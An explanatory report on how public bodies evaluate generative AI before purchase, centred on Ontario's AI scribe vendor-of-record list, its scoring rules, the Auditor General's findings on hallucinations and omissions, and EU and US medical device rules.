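# What evidence public bodies demand before buying generative AI for consequential work

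## What a public buyer can measure before it buys

Public procurement is how governments, hospitals, courts and other public bodies buy goods and services from outside suppliers. These bodies have recently begun to buy generative AI, which is software, mostly built on large language models, that produces text such as summaries, letters, clinical notes and answers to questions. Some of that text goes into consequential work, meaning work whose output can change a person's health, liberty, legal status, income or access to a public service. Examples include a letter refusing a benefit and, less obviously, a summary of an asylum interview, which an official may read instead of the full record.

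Many public bodies cannot build such tools themselves. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 officials in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that five of the cities could not develop AI in-house. The purchase is therefore when a public body has most leverage to demand proof that a tool works, and how much proof it gets depends a good deal on the procurement route it uses.

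### Where a purchase leaves room for evidence

In a full purchase, officials start with market research, looking at what suppliers offer and watching demonstrations. They then publish a tender, a document that sets out what the body needs and invites bids. They score the bids and award a contract to the winner. A small group of staff tries the product in a pilot, and if the pilot goes well, the body rolls the product out to the whole organisation. Some bodies hold the pilot before the award, which leaves them freer not to buy.

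In one city that Johnson and colleagues describe, ten evaluators gave each bid between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the qualifications of the project team, then met to pick three bidders for a live demonstration. Under this kind of scoring, accuracy counts only if it is one of the criteria, and only in proportion to its weight, which is the issue in Ontario's purchase of AI scribes for doctors. With a passing threshold, the buyer rejects any product that falls below a minimum result on one measure, whatever its other scores. Johnson and colleagues' interviews also covered a chatbot purchase in which the risk of wrong answers was "not part of the conversation" with the supplier. Cities also had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind a supplier's paywall, and several officials regretted the terms once problems appeared.

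The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the buying rule for US federal agencies, calls for evidence at most stages of a purchase. During market research, agencies should seek demonstrations under near-real conditions. Before award, they must test the proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable". Contracts must let the agency keep evaluating the system on test data that it chooses and the supplier cannot see, since a supplier who knows the test can tune the product to it. Agencies should also decide, where practicable, what would make them stop using the system. The qualifiers leave agencies room to do rather little, but the steps are a fair guide to what any buyer could ask for.

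Public bodies can acquire AI in several ways that bypass most of the checks they could make before buying. Johnson and colleagues found staff using free tools, buying tools on a government payment card below the price at which tender rules apply, or "piggybacking" on a contract that another government had already negotiated. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) also describes purchases that nobody planned as AI. In one example, an AI component that could affect the handling of claims turned up after the procurement process had begun.

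Existing licences probably create the widest of these gaps. When the supplier of a body's office software adds an AI assistant to it, the body can switch the assistant on without a tender, so the supplier never has to produce results. The only stages left are an optional pilot and the rollout. The federal rule does little to close this gap, because it exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, and tells agencies only to consider requiring advance notice of new AI features.

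### Four measures

Time saved is the staff time that a tool frees, in minutes, either timed or estimated by users. It is the easiest result to collect and also the easiest to misread. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft. One checks it against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Judged on time alone, the second analyst did better, despite not checking the draft. The paper also cites an experiment in which consultants used a model on a task slightly beyond its abilities. They worked faster than consultants without the model but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

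Accuracy is the share of outputs, or of statements in them, that are correct and complete when someone checks them against the source. The two main types of error are hallucinations, which are statements the source does not support, and omissions, which are important details the output leaves out. The accuracy figure depends heavily on who checks and how strictly. *One note in three* (2026) reports an audit of 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard the auditors applied. An accuracy percentage in a bid therefore means little without the checking instructions used to produce it.

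Error severity is how bad the result would be if someone acted on the error. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that, in a test of replies to patients drafted by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, 7.1% could have put the patient at risk if sent unedited and 0.6% carried a risk of death, mostly because the draft failed to tell the patient to seek care at once. A single error rate would not have separated these two levels of risk. Severity is not hard to record. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which physicians reviewed 356 AI-drafted notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Medical device regulators use a similar idea when they sort products by the severity of possible harm.

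Downstream harm is the injury, loss or wrong decision suffered by the person whose case the tool was used on. It appears in incident reports, complaints and successful appeals, but many people who suffer a wrong decision never appeal. A buyer can observe this harm only once staff use the tool on real cases, and has to estimate it before then.

### What each kind of evidence can support

The supplier's declaration ranks lowest, and is called self-attestation if the buyer accepts it without supporting proof. A user survey adds the views of people who aren't selling the tool, but they can report only the errors they noticed. In blind marking, assessors grade outputs without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. This measures accuracy and, with a suitable scale, the severity of errors, but it doesn't show what staff would have produced on their own. A comparison group of staff or cases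 without the tool provides that baseline, although staff who volunteer to use the tool may differ from those who don't. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the tool at random, so it gives the strongest evidence of whether the tool caused the result.

Monitoring after rollout is hard to place in this order. It gives weak evidence about causes and comes too late to prevent the purchase, but it is the only way a buyer can watch for rare errors and downstream harm over thousands of real cases. It also picks up changes in staff behaviour. The Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot for benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles that raised accuracy in a randomised trial, but its use tended to decline during the 14-week pilot.

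*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these methods to one tool and got conflicting results. The tool drafted follow-up questions for Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. Eight officials worked through historical claims with the tool in some weeks and without it in others, in random order. Two of the results would have persuaded many buyers. All eight officials called the tool useful, and in blind comparisons, markers preferred the model's unedited drafts 54% of the time and the questions Colorado had originally sent 31% of the time.

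In the randomised comparison, officials with the tool finished four seconds sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the markers found no clear gain in quality. This result differed from the comparison with historical files partly because officials in the trial, even without the tool, wrote better questions than those in the files, so the earlier comparison had overstated the tool's benefit. The trial was small and used a small open model far weaker than today's systems, so it is weak evidence of what a current model would do for the same officials, but the gap between the two methods is a more durable finding.

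### Putting the measures together

A buyer can combine error rates, severity and human review into one estimate of downstream harm:

*expected harm = number of cases × the sum, over error types, of (error rate × share missed in human review × cost if missed)*

Human review here means a person checks the output before acting on it. In an invented example, two tools each save 20 minutes on each of 1,000 cases, or about 333 hours, worth £10,000 at £30 an hour. Reviewers miss half of all errors. Tool A errs in 5% of cases, and its errors are all trivial, costing £10 each. Tool B errs in 1% of cases, but one in ten of its errors is a wrongful refusal that costs the applicant £50,000. The rest cost £10 each.

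| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of time saved | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Cases with an error | 50 | 10 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 25 | 5 |
| Expected harm | £250 | about £25,000 |
| Time saved less expected harm | £9,750 gain | about £15,000 loss |

Time saved does not distinguish the tools, and the more accurate tool is the worse choice. Tool B would break even only if reviewers caught about four in five of the wrongful refusals. The bottom row also doesn't show that the agency keeps the £10,000 while the applicants bear the loss.

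Putting a price on a wrongful refusal is uncomfortable, and some buyers will decline to do it. Lijo suggests instead calculating the cost per error at which the tool stops saving money, by dividing the value of the minutes saved per case by the extra errors per case that slip through. If unaided staff made no errors, that threshold would be about £400 for Tool A and £2,000 for Tool B. Officials then only have to judge whether a typical missed error costs more than the threshold. For Tool B, a typical missed error costs roughly £5,000, which is above it.

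Unaided staff also make errors. Magesh and colleagues cite a finding that 44% of denials of food stamps, the US food-aid benefit, are incorrect. A fair comparison requires the buyer to apply the formula to the existing process as well and compare the two totals. A tool with alarming errors may still do better than unaided staff, but the buyer cannot know this without a comparison group.

Rare, severe errors are also hard to find in a pilot. Tool B produces one wrongful refusal per 1,000 cases. Assessors who marked 356 outputs, the number in the scribe pilot above, would have about a 30% chance of seeing at least one. By the standard statistical rule that Lijo applies, a buyer needs to check roughly 3,000 cases and find no wrongful refusals before it can claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000.

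### How well people catch AI errors

Most buyers rely on human review to keep the missed share low. The assumption that reviewers miss half of all errors is invented, but it is close to what experiments have found. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published detection rates for omissions. In a preliminary review study with three participants, reported in *CARE* (Bedi and colleagues, 2026), clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Fox and colleagues treat that figure as an optimistic upper bound. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words, an easier task, caught between 42% and 92% of them, with a mean of 61.8%.

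Wrong AI suggestions can also make people less accurate than they would be alone. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 125 benefits caseworkers took a test of 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps. Some saw no suggestions. The others saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers had set in advance, from 53% to 100%, so the result does not depend on the quality of one model. The most accurate suggestions raised caseworkers' scores by 27 percentage points, from 49%. But on easy questions, which 75% of unaided caseworkers got right, an incorrect suggestion cut that share to about 30%. This is a rough estimate, because only four easy questions came with incorrect suggestions. Caseworkers' opinion of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its real accuracy, so user surveys may also be a poor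 guide to it.

Training does not seem to remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians worked through fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT answers contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician.

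Some designs do help reviewers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether court filings met a set of legal requirements before a judgment against a defendant who had not responded. With an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by more than a quarter. Checking may have become easier because the requirements were explicit and the evidence was on the page. Open-ended summaries offer neither advantage, and omissions are especially hard to catch because there is no sentence to check.

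A second AI model cannot yet dependably replace the human reviewer. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI systems, tested eight designs of automated checker on clinical notes. When they paired a flawed note with its correct version, the checkers did well on added or altered facts but scored 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, where 0.5 is chance. The best method they developed flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission.

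The share of errors that reviewers miss also depends on what they believe about the tool. Lijo told an AI reviewer that a drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it did. That reviewer checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, while a correctly informed reviewer let none through. The experiment involved no people, but if staff behave at all similarly, a supplier's inflated accuracy claim would mislead the buyer before the sale and cause staff to miss more errors after it.

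Three questions therefore apply to any purchase of this kind. Did the evidence come from the supplier, the buyer's own staff, or someone with no stake in the outcome? Which of the four measures did it cover? What result would have stopped the purchase? For Tool B, the answer to the last question could be as simple as one wrongful refusal in 3,000 checked cases, provided somebody wrote it down before the pilot began.

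## Ontario's purchase of AI scribes for doctors

In April 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario opened a list of approved AI scribes for doctors, nurse practitioners, therapists and other health workers. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, selected 20 vendors through a competition. It consulted the Ministry of Health, the provincial agency Ontario Health, and OntarioMD, an organisation that helps doctors adopt digital tools.

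The list is a vendor of record arrangement, in which Supply Ontario vets the suppliers once and clinics then buy from any of them. Clinics avoid running their own tenders, but they may buy a product with flaws that the central check missed. They may also buy a scribe that isn't on the list, so rejecting a weak product would not have kept it out of every clinic. The list works more as a recommendation, and doctors had reason to trust it. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe VOR program created for Ontario doctors* (2025) quotes OntarioMD's chief medical officer, Chandi Chandrasena, calling it "a curated selection built around real-world clinical needs". OntarioMD tells clinicians that the vendors "meet Ontario's privacy and security standards".

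These products faced few other public checks before reaching patients. One participant at a June 2026 meeting, summarised in the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), noted that AI scribes generally fall outside Canada's rules for medical devices. The Auditor General of Ontario's special report of 12 May, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), gives the fullest account of what Supply Ontario checked.

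### A pass mark with no minimum for accuracy

Bidding had two stages. In the first, vendors declared whether their products met certain requirements, such as having security controls and generating comprehensive notes, and those that declared compliance moved on. In the second, evaluators scored each bid out of 530 points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
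|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, excluding bias | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| System security controls | 63 | 12% | 45 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format (templates, languages, several speakers) | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Business (interface, training, pricing) | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
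| Independent security audit report | 20 | 4% | 7 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 2% | 3 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

Bidders needed 371 of 530 points (70%) to pass, and no criterion had its own minimum score. A bidder could therefore lose up to 159 points on any mix of criteria and still pass. One that scored zero for accuracy (20 points), bias controls (10) and system security (63) could still get 437 points. If it also scored zero for the other security evidence, which was the audit report and the two assessments (30 points in total), it could still get 407.

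Accuracy scores had almost no effect on whether a bidder passed. A bidder with no points for accuracy needed to average about 73% on everything else, instead of 70%. The average approved vendor scored 405 and would still have passed, with 393, if evaluators had given it no points for accuracy.

The domestic presence criterion covered matters such as local partnerships, ownership and the location of the headquarters. It was worth 159 points, exactly the number a bidder could lose and still pass, so a vendor with no presence in Ontario needed full marks on every other criterion. A province may have good economic reasons to favour local firms, but having a local headquarters doesn't make a firm's clinical notes more accurate.

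Raising the weight of accuracy would have helped less than setting a minimum score for it. With a pass mark of 70%, a zero on one criterion guarantees failure only if that criterion carries more than 30% of the points, and at most three criteria can carry that much. A buyer can set minimum scores for any number of criteria without changing their weights. If Supply Ontario had required at least 15 of the 20 accuracy points, a vendor with the average score of 12 would have failed, whatever its score for local presence.

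Thresholds make the quality of the test more important. A poor test does little damage when accuracy counts for only 4% of the score, but if failing it can exclude a vendor, the buyer needs to know that a failing product is really worse than a passing one.

### What the test found

The accuracy score came from one exercise, in which Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings of conversations between health professionals and patients. The vendors ran the recordings through their own systems and sent back the notes, and medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health judged whether each note was accurate and complete. This was better evidence than a sales presentation because clinicians judged actual output and every product was tested on the same material.

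All 20 approved vendors produced at least one inaccuracy. The Auditor General grouped the evaluators' comments into three types:

- Nine vendors' notes contained hallucinations. Some added steps to the treatment plan that nobody had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Others stated that there were "no masses found" or that the patient had anxiety, though neither had come up.
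- Twelve vendors' notes named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen vendors' notes missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

Seventeen vendors missed mental-health details in at least one of two tests, including six that missed them in both. The audit's text gives both counts, but its figure on inaccuracies lists only the six under incomplete information. The *Scaling Up* summary also gives only the lower count, as 30% of vendors, so readers who see only that would think omissions were the least common problem when they were the most common. The six vendors with two incomplete notes and the 11 with one produced 23 incomplete notes out of 40.

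The published results sort errors by type but not by severity. A wrong drug might be nearly harmless or dangerous. A false "no masses found" could lead another doctor to drop a line of investigation. The evaluators were clinicians and could have graded each error by its potential harm, as physicians did in the 356-note scribe pilot described earlier. That grading would have given Supply Ontario much more information for little extra work.

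The test conditions also favoured the vendors, who produced the notes offline with no evaluator watching and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General noted that a vendor could have processed a recording several times or altered the result, though she did not report that any had done so. For example, a scribe that makes a serious error in half its notes has a one in four chance of producing notes without serious errors for both recordings on the first attempt. If the vendor ran each recording five times and submitted the best note for each, that chance would rise to about 94%, assuming that errors were independent between runs.

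A live demonstration removes most of that risk, and it was practical in this market. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded non-profit, ran a national scribe programme that drew on Ontario's early work. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that the programme's advisory group took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations. Infoway said in its announcement that its criteria included vendor capabilities, privacy, cybersecurity, integration with medical records and clinical usability.

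### What two recordings can prove

Suppose that one of the scribes had produced two notes with no serious error. How confident could Supply Ontario have been in it?

If a scribe makes a serious error in a share *p* of its notes, the chance that *n* notes in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The buyer can rule out an error rate, with 95% confidence, when a scribe that bad would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean run. The highest rate that remains plausible is therefore:

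*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For two notes this gives 78%. A scribe that made serious errors in 78% of its notes would still have about a 5% chance of passing a two-note test with no serious errors.

| Notes checked, all clean | Highest plausible rate of serious error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ruling out a serious-error rate above 1% takes about 299 notes with no serious errors. If one note has a serious error, the buyer needs 473 notes in total to rule out the same rate. Either sample is much larger than two recordings, but small compared with the roughly 1.2 million patient encounters a month that Infoway's programme supports, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. At that volume, a 1% error rate would put serious errors in roughly 12,000 draft notes every month.

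A small test can show that a product is bad much more easily than it can show that one is good. If a vendor's product makes an error in one of two notes, the buyer can be 95% confident that its true error rate is above 2.5%. For the six vendors whose products missed mental-health details in both notes, the same calculation puts the rate above 22%. Two recordings were therefore enough to justify a closer look at most of these products before approval, though they could not have shown that any of them was safe.

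Both calculations assume that the recordings resemble ordinary consultations, but the two scripts may not. They may have been unusually hard, or twelve products may have got the same drug name wrong. Pooling the 40 notes doesn't solve this, because they all come from the same two conversations. A buyer needs to test the products on many different consultations, with a range of accents, conditions and levels of background noise.

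Checking 299 notes from each of 20 vendors would mean marking 5,980 notes. Assuming a plausible ten minutes per note, that would take clinicians about 1,000 hours. A buyer could reduce the work by first checking 29 notes from each vendor, dropping the products with several serious errors, and running the longer test only on the rest. The time is also easier to justify when one purchase serves a whole province, because otherwise every clinic would have to run its own test or, more likely, none would.

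### Missing documents, bias tests and sign-off

Bidders also had to supply security documents, such as independent audit reports, or a timeline for supplying them later. All the vendors declared that they maintained the necessary documents. But according to the Auditor General, 11 of the 20 approved vendors submitted none of the recognised security reports or certificates, and five submitted neither a threat risk assessment nor a privacy impact assessment. The first examines how attackers could break into a system, and the second how the system might expose personal information.

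When a vendor did submit an audit report, the evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and whether it noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered the controls expected for AI. They also accepted vendors' word that patient data stayed in Canada.

Doctors would not learn this from the official list. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the public page for the arrangement, says vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification". Vendors could send documents later, which may explain part of the conflict with the audit, but a certificate promised for a later date is not evidence at the time of approval. Supply Ontario's *Vendor Feature Matrix Tender 20123 V2*, a comparison chart for buyers, gives every vendor a tick for encrypted backups, encryption and audit logs. The ticks look the same whether an outside auditor confirmed the feature or the vendor only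 declared it. The tender page also gives no accuracy results, so clinics cannot use the one test the province ran to choose between products.

Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they limit bias but did not ask for test results. If a scribe mishears patients with certain accents more often, those patients will have worse records, and an average accuracy score can hide the difference. Two recordings could not have revealed it either. A buyer would have to compare error rates between groups of speakers, which requires many notes from each group.

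As a last safeguard, OntarioMD's guidelines told doctors to check the generated notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended a compulsory confirmation step. She also cited England, where health service guidance tells organisations to use only scribes registered as medical devices. A confirmation step would record who accepted the note and might prompt some doctors to look again. It would not show how carefully they had read the note, and a busy doctor could confirm it without reading it.

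### How far the replies answer the audit

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give security, accuracy and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory first stage and the scored second stage together weighted them appropriately. This answers the narrow complaint that accuracy counted for only 4%, since the first stage also required comprehensive notes. But vendors passed the first stage by declaring that they met its requirements, so it added no proof that they did.

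The agency did agree to set minimum thresholds in future AI purchases, which is the more valuable concession given the arithmetic above. But its commitment is narrower than the recommendation. It says the thresholds will ensure that "security and privacy controls are emphasized" and does not mention accuracy, so an agency could meet the commitment and still approve a scribe that scored zero for the accuracy of its notes.

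Supply Ontario's other commitments vary in strength. It said that all current scribe contracts now call for an independent security report every year, and that it will require bias test results in future AI purchases. It promised only to "consider" live demonstrations, and it will work with vendors to see whether compulsory confirmation by doctors is feasible.

The argument made by Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, relied mainly on human review. CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* reports that he argued that doctors make the final decisions on prescribing, and that the errors arose in testing, not in real use. CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* quotes him as saying of the software, "That's not actually in operational use with doctors". In the same reply, he described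 the hours that doctors using scribes had saved. The Auditor General, Shelley Spence, answered that her own doctor had used a scribe during a recent visit.

Crawford was right that the audit documented errors in a test and none in patients' records. But a test before purchase is meant to inform the decision to buy, and the products that made the errors were still approved. Crawford's point would be stronger if Supply Ontario had sent the faulty products back and retested them before listing them.

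A better argument, which many doctors make, is that a human reviews the notes. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), the emergency physician Henry Li compares scribes to dictation software, whose output doctors also have to check. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compares them to a medical student writing the notes. Some doctors now spell out drug names or give both the brand and generic names, which should reduce the most common factual error in Ontario's test.

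The comparison with dictation is limited because an AI scribe also omits details and interprets changes of mind. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation in which the clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint and then chose a wrist brace instead. The scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. Omissions are even harder to catch. Clinicians in the small experiment cited earlier missed about half of them even with the source available. A doctor who was in the room may catch more because they know what mattered, or fewer because they are working from memory at the end of a long clinic. If doctors caught half of the omissions in Ontario's test, about 29% of the notes would still lack mental-health details. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) also argue in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* that clinical review does not guarantee accuracy,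 and they urge patients to refuse the tools.

Crawford's other figure, a saving of five to seven hours a week, doesn't address the accuracy findings and is much higher than some measured results. One US study that Glauser cites found that documentation time fell by 16 minutes for every eight hours of patient care, or about 80 minutes over 40 hours. The settings differ, and scribes may well save family doctors more. In an independent evaluation of the national programme, summarised by the C.D. Howe Institute, about three-quarters of clinicians reported saving time. Roughly a fifth of that group, or 15% of all the clinicians, used that time to see or take on more patients. About 80% reported a significant reduction in cognitive load, a real benefit that isn't captured by measuring time saved.

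Will Falk, a Toronto consultant who has written on AI in Canadian health care, criticizes the audit in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). He argues that it assessed 2024 products that newer and better systems have since replaced, that every serious deployment assumes clinician review, and that the audit covers the procurement, not current use. The audit does not date the test, but 2024 is plausible, since the list took effect in April 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, so the error counts are poor evidence about what the same vendors sell today.

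Scribes have improved, but the 2026 audit of three commercial products described earlier still found failures in more than a quarter of notes, even under its most lenient standard. Falk's argument also does not address the scoring rules, which let a poor scribe pass in 2024 and would still let one pass now. If products change this quickly, a single test is weak support for an arrangement that runs until April 2028. Supply Ontario could answer both Falk and the Auditor General by testing the current versions and publishing the results.

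Falk has a stronger case when he warns that doctors without approved scribes will turn to unmanaged consumer tools. The one incident in the audit's account of scribes fits this concern. In September 2024, before the list existed, an unapproved transcription tool recorded a discussion of patients at an Ontario hospital and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. A list of vetted products could help prevent such cases if the vetting is sound. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes, consider the quality of the vetting the main issue. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they argue that the hallucinations mattered less than the agency's reliance on unverified claims from vendors.

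### What has happened since

A month after the audit, the journalists Giancola and Vescera reported in *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news* that the website of ADGScribe, one of the approved tools, carried testimonials from two doctors who do not appear to exist. This was another claim that nobody seems to have checked. The journalists found neither name in the provincial and territorial physician registries they checked, and they found the same headshots elsewhere under other names. The company did not respond to their questions. The finding does not show whether ADGScribe's notes are accurate, but a basic check of the vendor's references could have raised doubts about the testimonials before approval.

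France Gélinas, the opposition's health critic, called for the province to restart the process and make every vendor reapply. Instead, the public list has grown to 29 vendors, including ADGScribe's parent company. Supply Ontario (2026) had reopened the competition in January 2026, before the audit came out, but only to new vendors, so the original 20 did not have to compete again.

The government says it has acted on some of the recommendations. The C.D. Howe Institute notes that the Auditor General's office follows up after two years and again after five. The first follow-up would therefore come around May 2028. The current arrangement expires just before then, unless Supply Ontario uses its option to extend it by a year.

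Ontario's next large purchase of health software may offer an earlier sign of change. According to Santis Health (2026), the province launched a competition in July 2026 for a provincewide primary care medical record system, again through a vendor of record list. Raza and Spithoff had urged Supply Ontario to apply the lessons from the scribe purchase before this one began. The promised thresholds cover "future AI-related systems", so there is some doubt whether they apply to a records system.

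There is no public evidence so far that an approved scribe has injured a patient. In June 2026 a spokesperson for the health minister told Giancola and Vescera that roughly 5,000 Ontario doctors used scribes and that the government knew of no reports of harm to patients. This is mildly reassuring, but harm gets reported only if someone notices that a note is wrong, connects it to an injury and tells the authorities. A missing detail about a patient's mental health might affect care months later, when the patient sees a different doctor who has no reason to suspect the note.

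Scribes make errors in real consultations. Nihal Haque, a Toronto geriatrician who finds his scribe highly accurate, told Glauser that it once recorded that a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week did not drink. He corrected the note at once. Nobody knows how often other doctors miss such errors, and one of Ontario's privacy criteria makes it harder to find out. Supply Ontario says that a scribe should destroy its notes once the clinician has reviewed them and uploaded the final version. This protects patients' information but removes the draft that an investigator would need to see what the scribe got wrong and what the doctor corrected. To measure harm from scribes in use, the province would have to ask a sample of patients for permission to keep the recordings and drafts.

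## What medical device regulators require before sale

Ontario's vendors never had to show a regulator that their products' notes were accurate, because AI scribes generally fall outside Canada's rules for medical devices. A firm whose product does count as a medical device must assemble evidence before the first sale, and it needs more evidence if an error could do a patient more harm. Ontario's scoring did not tie evidence to potential harm. The European Union and the United States both do so for medical devices, and public buyers could copy parts of either system. Neither system guarantees strong evidence, however, and the US has authorised hundreds of AI devices with no published clinical study.

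### From intended purpose to risk class

Regulators begin with a product's intended purpose, which is the use its maker declares in labels, instructions and advertising. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a guide for software firms, this declaration almost entirely determines whether software is a medical device in the EU and which risk class it falls into. Two firms could therefore sell the same language model, one as an office tool with no clinical evidence and the other as a diagnostic aid with extensive evidence.

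The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information used to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa at least. It is in IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Some software that monitors the body is also in IIa or IIb, and all other software is in class I. The class depends on the worst result a wrong decision could have, so a maker can't lower it by showing that errors are rare.

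The national regulators in the Medical Device Coordination Group turned the rule into a grid in their *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). The grid combines the patient's condition with how directly the software's output leads to a decision.

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
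|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, reported an example from the guidance in which software for diagnosing cancer falls in class III.

The class also determines who checks the evidence. Makers of class I software generally declare their own compliance, under threat of legal penalties. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, which is an independent organisation approved by a national authority, must assess the maker before sale. It examines a sample of product files in classes IIa and IIb, and every product's file in class III.

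### The three US routes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most devices in the lowest class need no review before sale. Devices that do need review reach the market by one of three main routes.

| Route | Typical product | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, with a similar device already on sale | The product is "substantially equivalent" to the older device: it has the same intended purpose and is as safe and effective |
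| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on sale | The product is itself safe and effective, given the controls that the FDA sets for the new type |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Valid scientific evidence, usually including clinical studies, gives reasonable assurance that the product is safe and effective |

Under the US 510(k) route, a maker shows that its device is equivalent to an older one. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them by this route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) object in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that the older device may never have had strong clinical evidence either, so gaps in evidence can pass from one product to the next.

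The FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, without a clinical study. A doctor sets the treatment plan, the patient reports blood sugar readings by voice or text, and the app replies with instructions. According to the law firm Steptoe, a language model conducts the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc compares the app with an older insulin-dosing system and marks clinical studies "Not applicable". The maker supplied usability studies with patients and clinicians, software test records and a cybersecurity file. The FDA classified the app under a regulation for calculators of lung function.

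This may be enough for the dosing part, since engineers can test fixed rules thoroughly without patients, but it is less clear that it is enough for a language model that has to understand what a patient says.

### Estimating harm, and watching for it after sale

Makers in both systems commonly follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm (Lenz 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*).

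The maker first lists what could go wrong, such as a summary that omits a drug allergy. It then estimates how often each failure would injure someone and how badly. Suppose the software omits an allergy in one of every 500 summaries, doctors miss half of those omissions, and one missed omission in 20 leads to a serious reaction. The probability of serious harm is 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.05, or one in 20,000 summaries. The maker compares that figure with the limit on acceptable risk in its own plan and must reduce the risk if it is too high.

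ISO 14971 ranks the ways of reducing risk. A safer design comes first, such as software that copies allergies directly from the record without involving the language model. Protective features come second, such as an alert when the summary and the allergy list disagree. Warnings and training come last. By that ranking, Ontario's instruction that doctors should check every note was the weakest available control. The standard sets no numerical limit on risk. Each maker can choose its own limit but must write it down, which Ontario never did for accuracy.

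Clinical evaluation is a separate task with three parts. The maker has to show that the software's output has an accepted scientific link to the patient's condition, that the software produces that output correctly from the input, and that it performs as claimed in the intended patients. The EU requires a clinical evaluation for every class of device, but not always a trial. Makers can use published research and data from equivalent devices, and clinical investigations are the norm only for class III and implanted devices. The FDA endorsed the same three parts in 2017 guidance but withdrew that guidance on 7 January 2026, as reported in Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The legal standards for the three routes didn't change.

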